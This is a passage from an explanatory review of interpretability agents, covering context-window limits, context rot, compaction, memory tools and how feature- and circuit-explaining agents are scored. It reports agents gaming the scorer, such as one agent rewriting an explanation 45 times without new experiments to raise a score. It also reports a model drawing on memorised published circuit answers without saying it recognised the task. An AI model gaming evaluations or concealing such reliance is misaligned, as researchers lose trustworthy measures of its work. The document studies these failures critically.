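# Memory, context limits and combining parallel runs in long investigations by interpretability agents

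## How an interpretability agent works and why it runs out of context

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers don't write the steps in between; they emerge from training, which sets billions of adjustable weights. The trained model doesn't come with a description of what each part does, so interpretability researchers try to work this out and check their explanations by experiment.

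Much of that work is slow and repetitive, and researchers have begun to hand some of it to language models. An interpretability agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses and runs experiments on another model, called the target model, and then reports what it found. A run is one agent's investigation, from its first instruction to its final report. A long run can produce more evidence than the agent can hold, or use well, at one time. Developers respond by improving the records an agent keeps during a run, or by starting many runs and combining their findings. Both approaches cost money and neither guarantees a better conclusion, so developers need to know how much each adds to the chance of being right, compared with one long run.

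### Activations, features, circuits and steering

The numbers a model computes while it processes a text are its activations. At every layer the model holds one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. A single number in that list rarely matches any idea a person would name, because models spread many concepts over the same numbers. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum:

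x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature and stays the same for every text, while its weight f changes with the text. At any given position, nearly all the weights are zero. If a feature has a large weight on passages from legal contracts and zero weight elsewhere, "contract language" is a reasonable first label for it.

A researcher can test such a label by steering, which means replacing x with x + αd while the model is writing to add a chosen amount α of the feature. If the output doesn't move towards contracts, the feature may only accompany contract language without helping to produce it.

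A circuit is a set of components inside the model that together carry out one task. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single position. One much-studied circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To explain a circuit, a researcher has to say what each head or MLP contributes.

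### From synthetic neurons to circuits

An early test of interpretability agents was FIND (function interpretation and description), a benchmark that researchers at MIT presented in December 2023. The researchers built its functions to imitate parts of neural networks, so they know the correct description of each. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a test on a synthetic neuron that responds to ground transportation. The agent cannot see the neuron's definition. It tries inputs such as "tree", "happiness" and "car", notices that "car" gets a higher response, and then tries planes and boats to find where the response stops. The agents did better than earlier automated methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the lead researchers, attributed this to insufficient sampling in regions where a function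 was noisy or irregular.

Rott Shaham and colleagues followed in 2024 with MAIA, a multimodal agent for studying real image models. It could find the images that most activated a neuron, then generate or edit images to check its guess. By 2026, agents were working on language-model circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in enough detail to follow it step by step.

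The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives one component of a circuit that human researchers had already located, along with precomputed measurements. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. The loop ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments.

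The agent has a small set of tools. One returns an attention head's pattern, which shows which earlier words the head draws on. Another, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an activation vector from the middle of the model, which gives the words the model would predict if it stopped there. A third, activation patching, tests whether a component affects the prediction. It runs the target model on two prompts, takes one component's output from the second run and inserts it into the first. If the prediction changes, the component carries information about a difference between the prompts that affects the prediction.

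In one experiment on the Mary and John task, the agent wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether the attention head under study worked only in sentences about giving. Haklay and colleagues' agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and made 14.2 tool calls for each component, and each call added text to its context.

### A token budget for an imagined investigation

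That accumulated text is the transcript, the full record of a run, including reasoning, tool calls and results. Its length is measured in tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. A token may be a single character or a whole word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and includes the model's own response in it.

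At the end of 2026, context windows of about a million tokens are standard for leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for a model released in September, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports a combined input and output limit of 1 million for a model launched in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages, by Anthropic's rule of thumb of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

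An agent can fill that in a long working session. Suppose it is looking for an unknown behaviour in a target model, and the items in its context have the following sizes. These sizes are assumptions, though the one for the opening instructions is roughly realistic. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* puts the system prompt of its coding agent alone at 4,200 tokens.

| Part of the transcript | Assumed size in tokens |
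|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and task, once | 10,000 |
| Reasoning, per step | 1,500 |
| Tool call with its test prompts, per step | 500 |
| Tool result, per step | 5,000 |

A result of 5,000 tokens is modest. It could be twenty answers of 250 tokens each from the target model, or a list of the 25 strongest features on each of ten prompts, at 20 tokens a feature. After n steps the transcript holds 10,000 + 7,000n tokens, so it fills a 200,000-token window after 27 steps and a million-token window after 141.

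The context window is large enough for an agent to study a single attention head, which takes 14 calls and about 100,000 tokens. But the largest circuit in Haklay and colleagues' collection has 64 heads. At the same rate, one run through all of them would need about 900 calls and 6.4 million tokens, more than six full windows. Printing raw activations would fill the window much faster. At four tokens a number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 16,000 tokens, so roughly sixty vectors would fill the window.

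The sum includes the model's reasoning because it can accumulate in the window while an agent works. According to Anthropic, its interface drops earlier reasoning when a user sends a new message, but the reasoning must stay with the tool results during a cycle of tool use. An agent that works alone for hours may never receive a new message. If the developer could discard all earlier reasoning, the same window would last for 180 steps.

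Longer runs also cost more, because the model processes the whole transcript again at each step. Over 140 steps, the imagined agent reads 69.5 million tokens to produce a transcript of just under one million. At the prices NDTV Profit gives for Gemini 4 Neon, the run costs about $213 if every token is charged in full, or about $17, excluding any storage fee, if the repeated part qualifies for the discount on cached input. Two separate runs of 70 steps would read only 35 million tokens between them. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns for one model on programming problems. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, most of which is probably re-reading.

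### Evidence that no longer fits

When the transcript reaches the context limit, Anthropic's interface stops the response and reports that the window is full. The software around the model must then remove part of the transcript before the agent can continue. It may clear old tool results and keep only a record that each call took place, as Anthropic suggests for results the agent can fetch again. It may also rely on notes of observations, hypotheses or results that the agent has saved outside the context window and can read back later.

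External notes do not fully make up for a small context window. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a 200,000-token window and one with a million-token window. Both could use workspace files, progress notes and summaries. The version with the larger window scored only 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The experiment did not test either version without notes, so it does not measure how much the notes helped.

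### Evidence that fits but goes unused

A result can also be in the context window without influencing the answer. Developers use the term "context rot" for the general pattern that performance falls as the context grows. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* describes the effect as slight and attributes it to attention being spread over more tokens and to old material distracting the model. Experiments have found anything from no loss to a collapse in performance, depending on the model and the task.

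Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of input length on its own. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, placed the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays. They also asked the models to recite the facts word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did with the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97%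 to 47%.

The same researchers then had a model copy out the relevant facts and solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. On school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had reached with no filler. The copied facts served as notes, and the method worked because the model could reliably find those facts in the long prompt.

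These models were small and are now old. Large commercial models were less affected in the same experiments. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained a few. NDTV Profit reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. The size of the drops that Du and colleagues measured is therefore not a reliable estimate for an agent of late 2026.

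There is still reason to expect a longer context to make an agent less accurate, especially when it has to link several facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median fall in accuracy of 10.4 points at the longer length. Most of the models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions and found that accuracy fell substantially on questions requiring several linked facts but was fairly stable on questions with one extractable answer. An interpretability agent constantly has to link facts, such as a patching result from step 12 and an attention pattern from step 90.

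The closest match to an interpretability agent's working conditions comes from web search. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open-weight models difficult questions from three benchmarks, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 turns, and repeated the experiments five times. They sorted the runs by whether the agent gave up, answered with stated doubts, answered confidently, or ran out of context or turns. Accuracy fell sharply as transcripts grew longer, but running out of context was seldom the reason. On the BrowseComp benchmark, Qwen3.5 answered 35.0% of questions correctly. In 53.4% of its runs it gave up or gave a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain, and it never ran out of context or turns.

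Harder questions lead to longer transcripts, so part of that decline reflects difficulty. Xia and colleagues partly controlled for this by grouping questions by how often the model solved them, and premature endings were common even among failures on questions the model usually got right. Premature endings became more frequent as records of unsuccessful attempts accumulated. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference. Qwen3.5's rate of premature endings went from 53.4% to 53.0%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of other studies, collects similar accounts of agents that lose sight of the original goal, reread files and repeat tool calls that have already failed.

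In one experiment, agents did worse on longer tasks mainly because more steps depended on earlier steps, rather than because the transcript was longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length with the natural transcript, a compressed one, or one padded with extra text. Each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural transcript, 33% with the padded one and 50% with the compressed one. The difference between the natural and padded conditions was well within chance. The padded agents scored lower overall than the natural ones, which agrees with Du and colleagues, but padding did not make them deteriorate faster as tasks grew longer. If this holds for interpretability, a larger context window or a shorter transcript will recover only part of the performance lost in a long run.

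### Evidence lost or distorted in a summary

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a transcript with a summary to free room in the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in recent agent software, which usually triggers it well before the window is full to avoid context rot. A summary leaves things out, and the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about a warning that came up during a long debugging session, but the summary covered only the debugging and left the warning out. Anthropic also says that the model writes the summary when the context is longest and its performance is worst.

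A badly timed summary can also lose information the agent needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* reports a case where a summary made at a fixed interval interrupted a line of reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified, so it had to guess. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which mismatched length settings caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with only a fragment of their history. They repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Nothing crashed, and the extra turns could have been mistaken for thoroughness.

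Distorted findings in a summary are harder to notice than missing ones. Haklay and colleagues re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the word just before the current one. Across 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A summary that keeps the label but omits the percentage makes a doubtful finding look established, and an agent that reads it fifty steps later has no reason to check.

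### Why research suffers more than a task with a visible end state

An interpretability agent's transcript and notes are the only record of what it has learned. Its experiments leave the target model unchanged, so the agent can't tell from the model which ideas it has already tried. A programming agent that loses part of its transcript can still read the program's files and run the tests, and if the tests pass, the dead ends it has forgotten hardly matter.

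Most of what an interpretability agent learns is which hypotheses are wrong. Haklay and colleagues' agent writes three to five hypotheses a round for 4.5 rounds, or about 14 to 22 per component, counting repeats, and submits one. Confidence in that one depends on the test results for the others. An agent that forgets it rejected a hypothesis may waste money testing it again, or adopt it because it sounds plausible and produce a wrong report.

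The number of failed hypotheses matters too. Suppose an agent tests twenty false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent that remembers only the hypothesis that passed will report strong evidence for it.

An agent needs to remember its failed attempts, but keeping each of them in full seems to do harm, given the finding that accumulated failures lead search agents to give up. The sensible compromise is to keep a short entry for each attempt, with the hypothesis, the experiment and the result, and to store the raw output where the agent can look it up.

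### Better records and more runs

Much of the work on long investigations tries to improve the records an agent keeps during a run. The agent may keep a file of observations, work in a notebook, or use tools that compress its history and answer questions about it. Models are also getting better at keeping and using notes without special tools, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 improves its outputs using its own notes. The alternative is to start more runs, each with an empty context window, and then combine their reports or transcripts into one conclusion, which is called aggregation.

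Xia and colleagues tested two approaches on the same questions: managing context within a run and combining several runs. Summarizing the context whenever it reached a set length raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp from 35.0% to 46.6%, but also raised the number of tool calls per question from 22 to 58. Their best method within a run, which hands parts of the task to sub-agents with their own context windows, reached 54.0% with about as many calls. A majority vote over several ordinary runs reached 52.7%, or 62.3% when the researchers discarded runs that ended with the agent giving up or unsure. Each added run takes about 22 more calls.

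Votes are easy to count on those questions because the answers are short. Reports on a model's internals are harder to compare because they may describe the same mechanism in different words. They may also agree because every run made the same mistake.

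## A feature-explaining agent that saves and recalls its own observations

Explaining one feature of a sparse autoencoder is among the smallest jobs for an interpretability agent. The explanation is only a sentence or two long, but the investigation can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent for this job in the Fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). It lost track of its findings in long runs, so they gave it one tool to save observations and another to read them back.

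The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) trained on two of its small language models. Parkhamchuk and Payne used the autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 16,000 features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automated explanations.

### Delphi and its scores

The agent's competitor was Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI that explains features in a single pass. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Delphi runs the target model over a large body of text and records where each feature activates. It then shows a language model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asks for a brief description of the pattern. The model writing the description does no experiments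 of its own.

Delphi then tests whether another model, the scorer, can use the description to make predictions. For the detection score, the scorer reads the description and a shuffled set of passages, and decides whether each passage activates the feature. For the fuzzing score, the software highlights some tokens in each passage, and the scorer decides whether they are the right ones. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a page on a feature-browsing website, the highlights are random in passages that don't activate the feature. For the embedding score, a small model, instead of the scorer, turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the score measures how reliably the activating passages lie closer to the description than the others. Random descriptions get about 51% on all three scores.

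Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and rejected 19 (38%). Seven had the wrong scope, seven described the input when the feature's effect on the output explained it better, two were false, and three were unclear or far too long. One of the long ones used 89 words to list days of the week and time expressions from event announcements. Wrong scope is a common complaint about automatic explanations, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that they tend to be too broad.

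### The agent's tools and order of work

The agent starts by gathering evidence. `latent_info` returns basic data on the feature, including the output tokens it promotes. Other tools return the passages with the strongest activations, passages sampled from weaker activation levels (`get_quantile_examples`), and passages that don't activate the feature (`get_non_activating_examples`). The weaker levels matter because they account for more than 98% of a feature's activations and look much noisier than the top examples.

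The agent then forms a hypothesis and tries to disprove it with `verify_hypothesis`, which Parkhamchuk and Payne found the most useful tool. The tool has four modes, which let the agent write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, matched pairs that differ only in the element the hypothesis names, or edge cases designed to refute the hypothesis. In one run, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone would activate a feature. It didn't, and the agent concluded that the feature responded to recorded evidence.

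The agent next steers with `steer_generation`, which can strengthen or suppress the feature. It then calls `score_explanation`, which returns Delphi's scores for the current draft, and it revises and repeats. Before it finishes, it checks whether the explanation holds across subjects and activation levels.

This procedure produced better explanations for some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns connected with television. The agent rarely used steering, however. About 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are best explained by their effect on the output, and describing that effect correctly doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score.

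### How findings got lost

The long runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens. The agent made useful observations throughout, but left many of them out of its explanation and relied on the most recent ones. A transcript of 60,000 tokens fits in a 200,000-token window, so at least in the shorter runs the agent could have overlooked findings that were still in its context.

In several runs the agent found a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and submitted a worse one. Like auditing agents, it also tended to keep refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started over.

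The run on feature 7 went wrong in a different way. The agent read the feature's data, guessed that the feature had several unrelated meanings, and tested four theories in five rounds of verification. It then rewrote its explanation 45 times in a row, trying to get a 2% higher score, without running another experiment. The final version had an embedding score of 73.1%.

A gain of that size could easily be luck. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 200 passages, and the detection and fuzzing scores that Parkhamchuk and Payne quote for single features are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 passages as well. A detection score of 80% on 200 passages has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. If 45 equally good versions were each scored on a fresh sample of 200 passages, the best would score about six points above the average by chance. If the passages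 were the same every time, the scores would vary less, but the agent would be fitting its wording to those passages.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) studied another agent that explains Gemma features. For each feature, they kept a one-shot explanation and four successive refinements and ranked all five on seven measures. The last refinement came first for only 13% to 23% of features, depending on the model and layer. Five equally good candidates would each come first 20% of the time, so by this measure the last refinement was no better than an arbitrary pick.

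The same arithmetic weakens their main result, that some refined version beat the one-shot explanation for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Four of the five candidates were refinements, so a random pick would be a refinement 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini the figure was 64%, so the one-shot explanation won more often than chance would predict.

An agent can avoid overwriting a good draft by saving every candidate with its test results and choosing among them at the end, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does. Their agent stops searching when the leading hypothesis stays the same, its rank barely improves and new tests produce no more counterexamples. A similar rule would probably have ended the feature 7 run long before the forty-fifth rewording.

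### What `remember_insight` and `recall_insights` do

Parkhamchuk and Payne's memory tools add two steps to a run. When the agent learns something it may need later, it calls `remember_insight` with a short statement of the observation, which the software stores outside the context window. Before writing its final explanation, the agent calls `recall_insights`, and the software returns the saved statements as a new tool result.

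In the run on recorded evidence, for example, the agent could save the observation that sentences about music videos don't activate the feature. A hundred thousand tokens later, the original test is far back in the transcript. Calling `recall_insights` puts the one-line observation, along with everything else the agent saved, near the point where the agent writes its answer. Du and colleagues' models similarly did better when they copied the relevant facts into a new prompt, although `recall_insights` leaves the old transcript in place.

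Parkhamchuk and Payne say that recalling findings before the final answer "consistently improved the output". Their published overview gives no measurements comparing otherwise identical runs with and without the tools, so the size of the gain is unknown. Recall seems to have helped, but they still list forgetting earlier insights among the agent's problems when they discuss the final results.

Part of the reason may be that the agent has to recognise at the time that an observation is important. Notes can also preserve mistakes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the feature that best represented a given concept, and found that the agents often misread their own measurements. A note that records only the agent's interpretation would carry such a misreading into the final answer.

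*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, a later agent that explains what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected. When a revision succeeds, DAFI saves it as a worked case, and it turns patterns that recur across cases into general advice for later investigations. On features that had not been used to build the saved cases and advice, 92.0% of explanations passed all of DAFI's tests when it had these notes, compared with 58.0% when it didn't.

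That is a large effect, but DAFI's notes contain advice on how to investigate, which it reuses on later features, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent uses `remember_insight` to save facts about the feature it is studying. DAFI also builds its notes from revisions that passed its own tests, so some of the advice may concern how to pass those tests. The result is good evidence that stored experience can help a feature-explaining agent, but it can't replace the missing figure for recall within a run.

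### The comparison on 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The researchers worked in Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and steer the model. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the number of features on which each method did best.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
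|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

Delphi's lead of 2.2 points over the agent is small, and each won 13 features, so neither is clearly better. Their scores have a correlation of 0.81 across features. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this to mean that the agent had come to write in Delphi's style, which they also saw happen as they revised the agent's instructions. But some features are easier to explain than others, and that alone would produce a correlation.

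The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, explaining every feature in this layer would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing Delphi explanations with an open Llama model costs $200 per million features. Detection and fuzzing scoring adds about 1.3 cents per feature, but the agent still costs at least 30 times as much.

Agents can do this work with fewer tokens. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent used about 17,000 per feature, at a cost of $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, while Liu and colleagues' agent used 758,000. The three projects applied different tests, so we can't tell from these figures which agent gave the best value. But an agent that finishes in 17,000 tokens is much less likely to lose track of its early findings.

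### Does the scorer penalise careful explanations?

The human experts' explanations scored far lower than those from either automated method. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scoring was at fault. The experts' explanations covered edge cases, effects on the output and the limits of the pattern, and the scorer had trouble applying all those qualifications.

Feature 1 supports them. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That explanation scored only 59%, even though it covers every passage that Delphi's covers. A scorer that applied it literally could lose points only on passages that contained "thus far" or "to date" but didn't activate the feature, and a random sample can't have included many of those. Most of the 38-point drop must come from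 how the scorer handled the longer sentence.

The embedding scores also fit this account. The experts came within two points of the others on this measure, which doesn't require a language model to apply the explanation. The measure is lenient, though, because an explanation can score well by mentioning the right subject.

The passages Delphi chooses do little to reward a precise explanation. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen inactive passages seldom contain the token in question, so these passages can't test whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. An expert who works out the right context gains almost nothing and risks confusing the scorer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis that has to separate the intended property from close alternatives,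 and random passages contain few of these.

Other evidence goes against Parkhamchuk and Payne. When Paulo and colleagues scored human explanations of 100 features, the median scores were 74% on detection and 75% on fuzzing, almost the same as for explanations by a large Llama model. So the scoring method doesn't give human explanations lower scores in general. The difference may come from the detailed style that the SPAR criteria encouraged, or from the scorer. Paulo and colleagues found that larger scorers gave higher scores to the same explanations, and a larger model than Haiku might have handled the qualifications in the experts' explanations better.

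Feature 7's low scores are harder to excuse. The expert described the feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that the explanation led the scorer towards the wrong passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the explanation was accurate in manual testing, but people who test their own explanation tend to write the sentences it brings to mind.

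Experts did much better than agents on a test that included causal effects. Tan and colleagues compared the feature each agent chose with one chosen by experts, using steering and passages on confusingly similar subjects. The experts' features scored 85.6 overall, and the best agent's scored 65.8. The gap was widest on steering, where the experts' features scored 57.8 and those of the top agent on that measure scored 31.5. Choosing a feature is a different task from describing one, and one of the test's three components sets the experts' score at 100 by definition. Still, the result makes it plausible that Delphi's scores miss much of what experts are good at.

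Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features limit the scores, because many have no clean pattern that fits in a sentence. The best scores averaged 91.6% on features whose activations fall mostly on a single token, and 76.7% on those with the most scattered activations. They call this weak evidence, which seems right because, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out, such scores make it hard to separate the interpretability of the feature from the quality of the explanation and the scoring.

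### The script that kept the best-scoring explanation

Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring result. It beat both Delphi and the full agent. They don't report its score or how many strategies it tried. They interpret its success as a sign that every approach they tried was drifting towards gaming the scorer.

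Trying several strategies is reasonable because a style of description that suits one feature can fail on another. The broad description "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for its feature, while the equally broad "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% for another. A script that tries both broad and narrow descriptions is more likely to include one that fits. It also keeps its best attempt, which the agent often failed to do.

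But the script used the same score to choose an explanation and to measure success, which guarantees an advantage even when the strategies are equally good. With five equally good strategies and a standard error of 2.8 points, the highest of five independent scores would exceed the average by about 3.3 points, more than the gap between Delphi and the agent. Averaging over many features doesn't remove the bias, because for each feature the script picks an explanation that scored highest partly by luck.

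The results by feature type give a rough idea of how much selection can add. If "best" in those results means the highest score that the experts, the agent or Delphi reached on each feature, the average over all 27 features is 85.5%. Choosing the highest-scoring of the three explanations for each feature would then gain 1.7 points over always using Delphi's, and some of that gain would be luck.

An example in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's data shows how noisy such scores can be. Two of their refined explanations for one feature describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in almost the same words. The agent tested each explanation on a different set of sentences. In one test, the sentences that should have activated the feature activated it more strongly than the controls did, by 2.24 standard deviations. In the other, they activated it less than the controls did,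 by 0.72. If a script had kept the higher-scoring explanation, its choice would have depended more on the test sentences than on the explanations.

Scoring the chosen explanation again on new passages would remove the effect of luck, but not the scorer's bias toward short, broad descriptions, which would affect the new scores too. Removing that bias requires a different kind of test from the one used for selection, such as near-miss sentences, steering or human judges. Liu and colleagues took a step in this direction by having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements of DAFI's explanations. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions about effects on the output and 80.4% of those about the connection between input and output.

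Without a test of that kind, the script's win is evidence that its explanations fit the scorer better, but we can't tell whether they were more often correct. The win is also evidence against using the long agent run to raise Delphi scores. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, writing and scoring five explanations would cost about six cents, less than a sixth of the cost of the agent's cheapest run.

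## Circuit-explaining agents that study one component at a time

A feature needs only a sentence or two of explanation, but a circuit can contain dozens of attention heads and MLPs that depend on one another. Two systems from 2026 make this manageable by investigating each component separately and including only the conclusions in the explanation of the whole circuit.

### A separate run for each head or MLP

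Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already located and explained.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the human account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient ("John gave a drink to") | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
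| Complete an acronym ("The Chief Executive Officer -> CE") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent starts each run with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, then goes through rounds of hypotheses and experiments. An average run uses roughly 100,000 tokens, regardless of circuit size.

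After the runs finish, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the final descriptions with their supporting evidence and groups the components by shared function. It works on one token position at a time, must place every component in a group, and runs no new experiments. The final report on one head is about 300 words long. If the others are similar, 64 reports total about 30,000 tokens, compared with about 6.4 million for the investigations behind them.

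### What a separate run can miss

Haklay and colleagues published part of the run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 Small. The agent saw that this head put more than 80% of its attention on the recipient's name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. It wrote five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whichever person is not acting, and that it attends more to the name mentioned first. To distinguish between the hypotheses, the agent replaced giving with talking and listening, swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and patched in the head's output from other sentences.

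The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the person who is not acting and promotes that name as the next word. In the human account, head 9.9 is a "name mover", which copies the name it attends to. It attends to Mary because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer it away from John, whose name appears twice. The agent therefore credited head 9.9 with a choice that depends on other heads.

The agent could hardly have discovered this with its tools. Its patching tool measures how changing one head affects the model's final prediction, but not how it affects another head's attention. The grouping step couldn't make up for this, because it had no experiments to draw on and listed groups without the connections between them.

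Grouping written descriptions works better when the descriptions already contain most of the answer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, grouped descriptions of features in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another while a model processes a prompt. GPT-5 mini grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches of 50, then merged or dropped groups in a final pass. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 prompts.

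On arithmetic, however, the groups were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores each feature's layer and position, and how features influence each other. A description of a single feature can mention Texas, but is much less likely to show how the steps of a calculation fit together.

*ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups features before describing them. The system profiles each feature by measuring which input tokens influence it and which outputs it promotes. It then groups features with similar profiles and describes each group from its average profile. Features that behave alike can therefore be grouped together even if separate descriptions would have used different words.

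### Why the agent did no better than a single pass

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 wrote each description from attention, logit-lens and patching results for ten prompts, without designing any experiments. GPT-5 then matched both systems' descriptions to the group descriptions in the human account. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, and neither agreed consistently with the human researchers.

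The scoring was too coarse to detect much of what extra experiments could add. GPT-5 had only two to seven human descriptions to choose from for each circuit. In the circuit for later years, one group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so knowing a component's type is enough to pick the right description. Many of the agent's experiments tested whether a head behaved the same way on unfamiliar sentences, and answering that more accurately would rarely change which human description was the closest match.

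Some of the human labels were also doubtful. The account of the box circuit labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about. When Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, only 12 heads attended most to that object in at least half of them. An agent that accurately described the other 28 could lose points.

Memorisation makes the comparison even harder to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit, it put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups without running an experiment. The one-shot system even used the term "name mover" for head 9.9. If both systems start from the published answer, comparing them can't show how much the experiments help.

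This is hard to detect from the transcripts. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. It also made good guesses about circuits it didn't remember. For example, it said it had no specific knowledge of the box circuit but outlined an algorithm close to the published one.

To test how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They replaced each result r with

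(1 − α)r + αr′

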